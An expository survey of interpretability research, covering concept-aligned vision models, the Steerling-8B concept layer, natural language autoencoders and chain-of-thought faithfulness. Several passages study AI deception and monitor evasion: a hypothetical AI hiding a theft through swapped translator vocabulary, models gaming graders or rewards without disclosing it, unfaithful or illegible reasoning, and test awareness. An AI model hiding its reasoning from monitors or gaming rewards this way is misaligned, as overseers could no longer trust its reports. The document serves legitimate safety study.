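If a model's concepts differ from human ones, designers can bring them closer. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did roughly what Sotala had proposed ten years earlier, but used odd-one-out choices instead of brain scans. They had noticed that vision models handle fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. One image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because the images shared colours, textures or backgrounds.

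The researchers first adjusted a large vision model, the teacher, so that its similarities would predict human choices. If S is the similarity between two images, the teacher's probability that images i and j belong together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)].

The researchers adjusted the teacher's representations with a linear transformation, using a penalty to limit changes to the fine distinctions it already made. The teacher then judged about 10 million new triplets of photographs, giving probabilities instead of single answers so that its judgements would also reflect how unsure people are. The researchers then trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities.

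To test the result, the researchers collected new human judgements at several levels of abstraction. On triplets from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority human answer 36–57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After retraining, they agreed 66–69% of the time. People agreed with one another 62% of the time, so the retrained models were better than a typical person at giving the majority answer. The retrained models also tended to be uncertain about the triplets that people were slow to answer. Two large multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did substantially worse than the retrained vision models, which suggests that size and exposure to language had not by themselves closed the gap with human judgements.

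The retrained models also classified images better in 32 of 40 comparisons when given a single labelled example of each class. On a set of natural photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence so far that using human concepts need not reduce performance. But the method encourages human-like categories without forbidding others, and people are already very good at recognising objects. A strict ban on other concepts could affect performance quite differently in a field like chemistry, where human intuitions are a poor guide. Muttenthaler and colleagues also doubt that a perfect match with people is always desirable, because human judgements vary between cultures and contain contradictions.

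### Same answers, different concepts

Suppose a person and a model see a cut diamond, a glass copy and a banana. Both choose the banana as the odd one out, the person because the other two look like jewels and the model because they sparkle. Then someone replaces the banana with an uncut diamond and identifies each stone. The person can put the two diamonds together, while a model that sorts only by sparkle still pairs the cut diamond with the glass.

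In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in VGG-16, an image classifier that neuroscientists often compare with people. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from its internal representations and extracted dimensions from them, as Du and colleagues had done. The network's similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55. But the network relied much more than people did on how things look, whereas people relied mainly on what things are. The researchers found the same visual bias in four other networks, though it was weaker in CLIP, which was trained on images with captions.

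Even dimensions with the same label differed between VGG-16 and humans. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it had high values for some images of cages and mesh, and very low values for some images of animals. The usual methods of inspection (heat maps of the relevant parts of an image, and artificial images designed to maximise a dimension) had mostly supported the labels that people gave. The differences became clear only when the researchers compared the network's dimensions directly with human ones.

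Mahner and colleagues then removed the dimensions one at a time to see which most influenced each choice. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. A network can therefore score high on an odd-one-out test while using concepts quite different from people's, and the difference may appear only in certain unusual cases.

A model's answers can also be more human-like than its internal representations. Du and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, a model that processes images and text, and found that people's similarity judgements correlated at 0.70 with the model's stated choices but at only 0.42 with its internal image features. The later, language-processing part of the model may account for some of this gap. For Llama 3.1, which they tested on text, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49.

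Comparing internal similarities has a mathematical limit as well. Put the representations of all the objects into a matrix X, one row per object. If similarity is the dot product of two rows, as in the work of Muttenthaler and colleagues, then XXᵀ contains every similarity. Now rotate the whole space with a matrix Q. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

Almost every number inside a model can change while every similarity between its representations stays the same. No similarity test could therefore distinguish a model that stores hardness in a single number from one that spreads it over thousands. Retraining on human similarities has the same limitation, because it doesn't determine where a concept is stored or which later steps use it. To find out whether "diamond" guides a plan, someone has to locate its representation, change it and see whether the plan changes.

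### What single neurons represent

Interpretability researchers have generally believed that many neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to several unrelated things. This would make concepts harder to locate by examining neurons one at a time, so researchers have looked for them in patterns spread across many neurons.

A neuron that responds to only one kind of thing may still not represent a human concept. It might respond to anything clear, faceted and expensive-looking, which would include both a diamond and a good glass copy. A concept may also depend on many neurons, even if each has a clear role of its own. Instead of searching for "diamond" after training, designers can try to give the concept a fixed place beforehand by making the model's predictions pass through a layer of named concepts.

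## Passing a model's predictions through a layer of named concepts

Engineers call a layer of named concepts a concept layer or concept bottleneck. If they reserve a unit for "diamond", they still have to make sure that the unit represents diamonds and that the model uses it when it plans, not only when it picks the next word.

### The original design

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification tasks. Such a model works in two steps:

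x → c → y

One function turns the input x into a list of concept values c, and another predicts the answer y from c. Suppose a jeweller wants a program that recognises diamonds from photographs and instrument readings. Its concepts might be "conducts heat well", "scratches glass" and "contains bubbles", each with a value between 0 and 1. The second step could then be as simple as

score for "diamond" = 2 × (conducts heat well) + 1 × (scratches glass) − 3 × (contains bubbles).

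If the program mistakes a speck of dust for a bubble, a real diamond scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The jeweller can see which concept went wrong, set it to 0 and get a score of 3.

Training such a model requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. A concept loss penalises wrong concept values, and a prediction loss penalises wrong answers. Engineers can train the two steps separately or together. If they train them together, the prediction loss also affects the concept values, which can change what those values mean.

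People make better decisions with a concept layer, at least under favourable conditions. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. One group classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and the other sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Some participants had no help, some saw only a model's answer, and others also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. Some of the participants who saw the concepts could also change them and see how the answer changed.

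With emails, participants' accuracy was 76% without help and 81–83% with any kind of help. When the model was wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. With sparrows, accuracy rose from 73% without help to 82% with concepts and 83% with concepts that people could change. About a third of the people who could change a concept never did. The others reached 86%, though this may be because they were more motivated.

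These participants had six concepts to check. The largest test of the idea in a language model uses more than 33,000.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, put a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its researchers first had to find concept labels for the training text, because no existing library covered web pages, mathematics and code together. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built one:

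1. They split 6.6 million documents into about 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage 10 to 15 tags for things like topic, purpose and tone, which produced nearly 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups with similar meanings, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The researchers discarded about 17,000 groups that a language model rated as incoherent.
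3. A language model named each remaining group and merged near-duplicates, leaving about 33,600 concepts. Short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment-relevant content brought the total to 33,732.
4. The researchers trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the labelled passages and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The same language model wrote the tags, named the groups and later judged the results, so the human checks are stronger evidence. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. They recognised a single concept in 55% of their responses and found the list incoherent in 17%. Eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written each name. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by people scored 3.50, and the names of similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

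So the names mostly fit their word lists, but the labels on individual passages are weaker. For passages the smaller model had not seen in training, the judge gave that model's labels an average score of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

A bigger limitation for concept restriction is that the concepts are mostly topics of the training text, according to Madsen and colleagues, and 38% belong to science. A unit for gemstones would be active whether a passage described guarding a diamond or stealing one. Someone checking an AI's plan needs concepts for what the AI is going to do, but only eight of the 33,732 labels are on the alignment-relevant list.

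### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual

Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words), and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens. At each position the transformer, the main body of the network, produces an internal representation h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model scores each possible token y directly from h, by taking the dot product of h and a vector W_y. A higher score makes the token more likely.

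Guide Labs' concept layer first divides h into three parts:

h = n + u + r

The part n is the sum of the named concepts' learned vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. The part u is computed the same way from another 101,196 unlabeled concepts that the model forms for itself. The residual r is what remains after subtracting n and u from h. In the later stages of training, each position could use at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

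Because a score is a dot product, it divides in the same way:

score(y) = n·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

Suppose the model is about to write "carat". A concept for gemstones has activation 0.9, and its vector's dot product with the vector for "carat" is 2, so it adds 1.8 to that word's score. A concept for jewellery shops adds another 0.3. The unnamed concepts add 0.6 and the residual adds 0.3, so the total score is 3.0, and an observer can trace 2.1 of it to named concepts.

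Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this division is exact. It would be exact even if n and u were meaningless, because r makes up any difference. Whether the named part represents the concepts it is named after depends on the training.

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss penalises wrong predictions of the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss penalises wrong concept activations.
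- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to match whatever a perfectly labelled named part would leave over.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't store the same information twice.

The concept loss needs an extra step, because the labels apply to whole passages and the activations to single tokens. If a concept's activation at token t is a_t, the model's estimate that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage is

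1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

Token activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 combine to give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, which training compares with the label. One strongly active token is enough to match a positive label, so the model has to learn on its own which words express the concept.

The researchers also used teacher forcing, replacing the model's named part with one computed from the correct labels. They did this every time at first, half the time by the end of the main training run, and never by the end of a shorter second run. Without teacher forcing, the model could use the concept activations to carry any information that helped it predict words. In a trial on a smaller model, reducing teacher forcing to zero during the main run did not harm language performance. But a rating of how well the concepts' top words matched their names levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about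 3.7 when the researchers kept teacher forcing at one half.

To measure how much the model relies on its concepts, Madsen and colleagues use a figure called concept contribution:

(|n·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|n·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |r·W_y|)

For "carat", the concept contribution is (2.1 + 0.6) / 3.0 = 90%, although named concepts supply only 70% of the score. If the named part were 0.6 and the unnamed part 2.1, the concept contribution would still be 90%, but named concepts would supply only 20% of the score. The two parts can also cancel. With a named part of 2, an unnamed part of −2 and a residual of 0.3, the concept contribution is 93%, even though the net score equals the residual.

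Steerling-8B's concept contribution was 85.1% after the main run, 87.6% after the second run and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. The residual accounts for about 11% in the final version. None of the four measures the researchers track shows how the other 89% divides between named and unnamed concepts, which is what someone reading the model's concepts would most want to know. The last stage of training also nearly doubled the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, from 1.55 to 2.86 as measured by the independence loss.

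Some unnamed concepts have a recognisable meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) examines which tokens each unnamed concept makes more likely, and reports concepts for British spelling, for "you" in six languages and for broken text encoding. On a coherence score computed from the model's internal representations, unnamed concepts mostly fell around 0.20–0.30 and named ones around 0.35–0.45. People may therefore be able to understand many of the unnamed concepts, but they have to guess the names after training, which a concept layer was meant to avoid.

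### What the layer costs

In image classification, adding a concept layer can reduce accuracy very little. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, trained several kinds of model to identify birds. An ordinary network was right 64.5% of the time and a concept bottleneck 63.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. The concepts in that dataset are visible features of birds, which suit the task well. It is much harder to list in advance everything that the next word of a text might depend on.

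Guide Labs has claimed from the start that the layer reduces language models' performance only slightly. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called this reduction a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained models of three sizes with and without the layer, and the learning curves almost overlapped. They described a layer with no residual, so every prediction had to come from named or unnamed concepts.

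Madsen and colleagues, who include all three of those researchers, later compared versions with and without a residual on a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the prediction loss was higher from the first tokens and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings to a text, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers kept the residual. These results are hard to reconcile with the almost overlapping curves of 2025, though the designs and training data may have differed in other ways.

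With the residual in place, the researchers compared models with and without the layer at several amounts of training computation, using both diffusion models, the type that Steerling-8B belongs to, and ordinary models that predict one token after another. Ten times as much computation reduced the loss of the ordinary models by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For diffusion models the figures were 11% and 15%. The extra loss from the layer did not grow with scale, and on these numbers it shrank.

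The researchers point out that part of that improvement is probably an artefact. The concept library is the same size for every model, so the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. It therefore hinders the smallest models much more than the larger ones, which makes progress look faster.

The comparison also covers only training runs much smaller than Steerling-8B's. The listed training budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, although Madsen and colleagues describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times the largest of these budgets. Extrapolating from the small models with a concept layer, the researchers predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual loss of 2.72. But Guide Labs did not train the same 8-billion-parameter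 model without the layer, so the results don't show how much better it would have performed.

Instead, the researchers compared Steerling-8B with other companies' and institutes' open models, which took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. These are their average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After instruction training (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
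| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B's scores in the first column as within about 10% of the other models' average. Steerling-8B beats the two weakest of those models but trails the other four by 8 to 16 points. After instruction training, it scores about a quarter below the others' average.

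The whole gap can't fairly be attributed to the concept layer, because the other models had more computation and different data. Madsen and colleagues also report two mistakes: the training text contained too little mathematics and code, and late in the main run they hid so many words that the model got worse at a test of general knowledge. For the same reasons, the table can't show that the layer barely reduces performance.

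The matched comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest a concept layer with a residual reduces performance only slightly. But the residual lets through any information the concepts fail to capture. When the researchers blocked that information, in a single trial on a small model, performance fell sharply. This result is more relevant to concept restriction, although the trial still allowed more than 100,000 unnamed concepts.

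### When a unit carries more than its label

A concept unit can mislead readers if it carries information that isn't part of the concept it is named for, a problem called leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit called "sports" that also encodes gender. The layer would correctly show how much the unit contributed to a prediction, but a reader who saw only "sports" wouldn't know that gender had influenced it.

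Leakage is easy to overlook because concept activations are usually continuous. Suppose a "diamond" unit is at 0.90 when a guard is in the room and 0.95 when the guard has left. Both values correctly indicate a diamond, and the concept loss differs little between them (0.105 against 0.051). But the next part of the network can use the difference to detect whether the guard is in the room.

One way to limit leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the network uses it, as Colamonaco and colleagues do. Both values then become 1, and the information about the guard is lost. Steerling-8B uses graded activations, so it relies on its concept loss and teacher forcing instead. Rounding can't fix a unit that switches on for the wrong reason. For example, a unit called "has stripes" may respond to a background that often appears behind striped animals.

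Bad labels can give a concept unit a meaning that differs from its name. Bogani and colleagues point out that the bird dataset Colamonaco and colleagues used assigns concept labels by species, not by photograph, so a bird seen from behind may be labeled "striped chest". A network can get that label right only by inferring the chest from other signs of the species, so training rewards it for giving the unit a different meaning.

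Colamonaco and colleagues designed a model that lets people inspect what each concept means. It cuts an image into parts and matches each part to the most similar of a limited set of learned example pictures, called prototypes. Each part then inherits the concepts listed for its prototype, so "red" means "looks like one of the prototypes that list red". To keep extra information out of a prototype's internal representation, the model recomputes that representation from the picture alone. Halfway through training, the researchers also replace every prototype with the most similar real image part.

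They tested whether people could use this to repair a model. After training on pictures of digits, some with deliberately wrong concept labels, the model had prototypes that paired a picture of one digit with the label of another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On bird photographs, the design was about as accurate as a standard concept bottleneck. On faces, it got 78.5% of concepts right, compared with 81.3% for the standard bottleneck. More prototypes improve accuracy but give people more pictures to check.

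Prototypes make labels easier to check, but only for concepts that people can identify from a picture. A prototype of a diamond would look the same as one of a good glass copy, and concepts like "harm" or "permission" have no typical picture.

For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues check a random sample of the named concepts. They list the tokens that each concept makes most likely and have a language model rate how well those tokens fit the concept's name. The average rating is about 3.8 out of 5. This measures a concept's effect on the output, not what activates it, so a "sports" concept whose activation also carried information about gender could still favour "football" and "coach" and score 5.

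### What happens before the layer

Even if every unit's label were exactly right, Steerling-8B would still do nearly all the computation behind its next word before reaching the concept layer. That layer comes after the last of the transformer's 32 layers.

The layer doesn't block anything at that point either, because the parts n, u and r always add up to h, so in normal use the layer passes on exactly the representation it received. Engineers could attach such a layer to any language model without changing its outputs. So the layer by itself cannot exclude any way of thinking, and any restriction must come from training. Of the three losses that Guide Labs added, only the concept loss could reshape the transformer during the main run, because the other two could adjust only the unnamed part.

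Suppose an AI of this kind is guarding a diamond and writes that it will move the stone to the east vault. The concept layer might show that concepts for gemstones and bank security raised the score of "vault". But the transformer may have picked the east vault because its lock is easy to open. That reason might not appear among the concepts, because the layer explains a word's score and the transformer chose the vault in earlier layers. A conceptual Doppelgänger in those layers could also serve the same function as the "diamond" concept without activating the unit of that name.

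When Steerling-8B starts a new block of text, it reuses internal representations that its transformer computed for earlier blocks. These representations come from before the concept layer, so a hidden consideration in them can influence later parts of the answer without having passed through a named concept.

Madsen and colleagues offer guarantees about particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and state that they do not claim people can understand the entire model. A sceptical forum post, *Steerling-8B*, suggested that training on concept labels might make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the last step, because removing a concept's contribution while leaving the residual unchanged changes the score by exactly that amount. The objection stands for the computation before the layer until someone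 tests it.

Guide Labs tested steering on 72 concepts by adding each concept's vector to the transformer's internal representations. A language model then rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. After the main training run, steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, a problem they associate with rarer concepts.

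The researchers then trained the model to respond to such additions, and the scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. This shows that the transformer can learn to use inserted concept vectors, but it isn't evidence that the model ordinarily reasons with them, especially since it responded poorly before the extra training. The experiments changed what a text was about, which is much easier to change than a decision in a plan.

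Designers could try to restrict more of the computation by placing concept layers between the transformer's earlier layers and removing the residual from each. The trial without a residual suggests that this could severely reduce the model's ability, particularly on tasks that need concepts missing from the library. A less drastic option is to leave the internal computation unrestricted and require that people can translate all or enough of it into ordinary language.

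## Putting a model's reasoning into human language

There are two main ways to put a model's reasoning into words. One is round-trip translation, in which one translator turns the model's internal representations into text and another turns the text back, so engineers can measure what the text left out. The other is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Unlike a translation, which describes reasoning that happens elsewhere, this written reasoning is part of how the model reaches its answer.

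### Representational tethers

Bricman's representational tethers use round-trip translation to change a model's reasoning as well as to read it. Bricman assumes that at some point in the model, all its information passes through a single representation, h. A translator, T, turns h into human terms, and a second translator, R, turns the result back into a representation. Like Sotala, Bricman considered using human brain activity as the human terms, but thought written language far more realistic.

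Training penalises two faults, which Bricman took from machine translation. A translation lacks adequacy if it loses content, and it lacks fluency if a native speaker would never put it that way. Bricman described the penalties in words. In symbols they amount to

total loss = task loss + α × ‖h − R(T(h))‖² + β × D(T(h)),

where D measures how far the text departs from ordinary human writing, and α and β set how heavily each fault counts. Neither penalty works alone. A translator could spell out every number in h with two endlessly repeated words, which would be perfectly adequate and unreadable. Or it could write pleasant English that has nothing to do with h.

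The model trains together with its translators, so training favors representations that can be recovered from the text. Bricman also suggested replacing h with R(T(h)), always or occasionally, so that the model has to continue from whatever the text preserved. Suppose an AI guarding a diamond represents that the east vault is empty and that its lock is easy to open. If T writes only "the east vault is empty", R can't recover the information about the lock, and the rest of the plan can't depend on it. This replacement resembles a concept layer without a residual, except that the model can use any sentence instead of a fixed list of concepts.

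The replacement restricts the model only if information can't get around it. If only one state is translated, information about the lock could still get through in representations from earlier in the text. Steerling-8B's concept layer could be bypassed in the same way.

The translations could also be impractical to read. The translation of one second of processing might take an hour to read, and even a short text might be as hard for us as a modern biochemistry textbook would be for a sixteenth-century scribe. Designers could penalise long or specialised text, but this would limit the model to thoughts that fit into short, plain sentences. Bricman expected that competitors might then switch the penalty off.

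### A wrong dictionary that passes the test

Bricman also considered a case in which both translators swap the words "red" and "blue":

a red flower → "a blue flower" → a red flower

a blue flower → "a red flower" → a blue flower

The reconstructed representation equals the original, so the adequacy penalty is zero. The fluency penalty is also small, since "a blue flower" is good English, but anyone who reads the text gets every colour wrong.

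The same trick could hide a theft. If the translators swap "diamond" and "copy", an AI that plans to take the diamond and leave the copy will appear to plan the opposite. Both sentences sound natural, and translating the swapped one back recovers the AI's original reasoning exactly.

The problem is general, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves. Let σ be any consistent swap of texts, and σ⁻¹ its reversal. One translator applies the swap after writing, and the other undoes it before reading:

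R(σ⁻¹(σ(T(h)))) = R(T(h)).

Any score that depends only on what comes back is therefore the same with and without the swap. Such a score, however high, can't guarantee that people who read the words in their usual sense will learn the truth.

This proof does not apply to Bricman's fluency penalty, because the penalty depends on the text itself. Human writing mentions red fire engines far more often than blue ones, so a translator that swapped "red" and "blue" would eventually sound odd. Bricman suspected that a swap that stays fluent in every context would be hard to find, and noted that a limited set of correctly matched representations and sentences would also help. Still, "diamond" and "copy" fit into many of the same sentences, so fluency gives less protection against swapping them, and that distinction matters a great deal to a guard. In experiments, some jointly trained translators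 have developed private wording of this kind, which is leakage at the level of sentences, and others have not.

### Turning internal representations into text

Most translators built so far are for reading a model without changing it. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open questions about another model's activations (its internal representations). Later systems called Activation Oracles do much the same. Both need training examples with known answers, and a question can lead the translator to invent something. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle trained at Anthropic produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

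Other tools, called lenses, translate a model's activations into single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a lens for the middle layers that shows intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. For the AI with the diamond, a lens might show "vault" and "lock", but not whether the AI means to lock the vault or pick the lock. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to concepts that take several tokens. One of its checks swaps the activation while keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed, to see whether their ranking changes.

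*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the closest relative of Bricman's tethers, the natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic developed and tried on several Claude models. It consists of two copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives one activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers of its copy, reads the description and outputs a vector. Training aims to make that vector match the original activation.

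The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the ones that lead to better reconstructions earn more reward. The researchers measure progress as

share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(T(h))‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

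An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The summaries, together with a penalty for drifting from the initial way of writing, serve roughly the same purpose as Bricman's fluency loss.

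Some of the descriptions clearly correspond to something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed the related words to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When this steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

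Replacing the activation outright with the reconstructed one, as Bricman proposed, did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in the older Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A model that always had to continue from translated states would need training to use them, and nobody has shown that a large model can do this without losing much of its ability.

The descriptions have also helped people find faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. In another test, AI auditors investigated a model that secretly tried to please the program grading it, for instance by putting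 chocolate in recipes. Auditors with the translator could find the cause without seeing the model's training data, a result the researchers had not reliably observed with earlier tools.

### How far to trust the translations

The translator also produces false statements. For a passage about Korean dynastic history, its output included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme are true more often than specific details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. The reconstructions improved during training, but the rate of false statements stayed about the same.

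*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this is a flaw in the test itself, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly describing what the activation does.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which statements the reconstruction depends on by changing them one at a time. The translator, built on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 0.84 on a scale from chance (0) to perfect reconstruction (1). Yet only about 2% of 1,517 specific statements made a detectable difference when Dingeto replaced them with false alternatives. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, a similar method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many details may also have been missing from the activation. Even so, the score mostly reflects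 the gist. A description of a diamond in the east vault might score almost as well if it put the diamond in the west vault.

Denamganaï tested whether people could use such text to tell a true account from a false one, with an AI judge standing in for them. For each of about 95 conversations per model, the judge saw one true statement and eight close but false variants. The score is

gain = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor),

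where accuracy is the share of false variants that rank below the true statement, and the floor is the accuracy with evidence from the wrong conversation. If the floor is 0.60 and the accuracy is 0.65, the gain is 12.5%. Reading the translations gave the judge a gain of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% for reading the conversations themselves. The translations were much better for working out which conversation a statement came from.

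A guard can usually read the conversation, so a translation is most useful for what the conversation leaves out, such as why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then asked the same questions without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the translations never mentioned the hint.

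*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a translator for Qwen3-8B. Bazzani and Mossing gave the translator activations from many layers instead of one, added a summary of earlier positions, and briefly rewarded true statements at the end of training. Its descriptions became more accurate and more informative on most tests, but were no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about this. Denamganaï's classifier makes it more likely that the translator fails to pass the information on, although that classifier read other models.

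Their results are better for information a model encodes but can't report. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book more accurately from translations of its own activations while reading the text than from the text itself. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of using translations may shrink in stronger models. With longer training, the translations at first revealed more about historical period and the methods behind mathematical answers, but then revealed less, even while the translator's reconstructions kept improving.

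Another option is to train the model to be easier to translate, as Bricman intended. Dingeto tried pulling a small model's activations towards their own reconstructions, which is close to the adequacy penalty. The activations lost whatever the reconstructions left out. Newly trained classifiers could no longer find that content in them, though the model predicted text as well as before. An AI trained this way might stop representing the weak lock in those activations instead of learning to mention it. Bricman's replacement step might help, since a model that needs the lock for its task would do worse without it, but Dingeto did not test that.

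Dingeto had more success with a method called RECAP, which trains the model so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In toy settings, newly trained translators stated those facts correctly almost every time. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the facts became easy for a classifier to read, but a translator stated them correctly only 44–46% of the time. Designers also have to choose the facts in advance, as they do with a concept layer.

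Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes them as not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also use a lot of compute, around 500 tokens per activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

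### Written reasoning

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is already in human language, so it needs no translation. Linch (2026) explains in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* that a model makes one pass through its network, writes down some intermediate thoughts and reads them back in for the next pass. Companies adopted the method because it lets models solve harder problems. People and weaker but more trusted models can also read the notes, which is an accidental benefit.

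The notes may still leave out what decided the answer. An AI might choose the east vault because a line in its instructions hinted at it, then write only about humidity. Researchers test for this by asking a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

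Training can greatly change how often models mention what influenced them. Turpin and colleagues gave models cues about which wrong answers would earn a high reward. Models that had first learned to acknowledge such cues mentioned their influence up to 94% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 11% and 1% for two comparison models. So a low rate doesn't mean that a model can't name what influenced it, and a high rate in one kind of test may depend on training for that test.

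Activation-to-text tools are another way to check what written reasoning omits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but translations of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a translation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became much more common. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

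The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was taking a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Nobody can check the translations against what the model believed. But the signs were more common when the researchers steered the model towards thinking about tests, and tended to be rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

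Reinforcement learning can also make a model's written reasoning harder to read. Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) and found that, apart from Claude models, they often wrote illegible reasoning followed by readable answers. Accuracy fell by 53% when a model could use only the legible parts. But among repeated attempts at the same question, less legible reasoning was no more successful, so it is unclear how much the illegible passages help.

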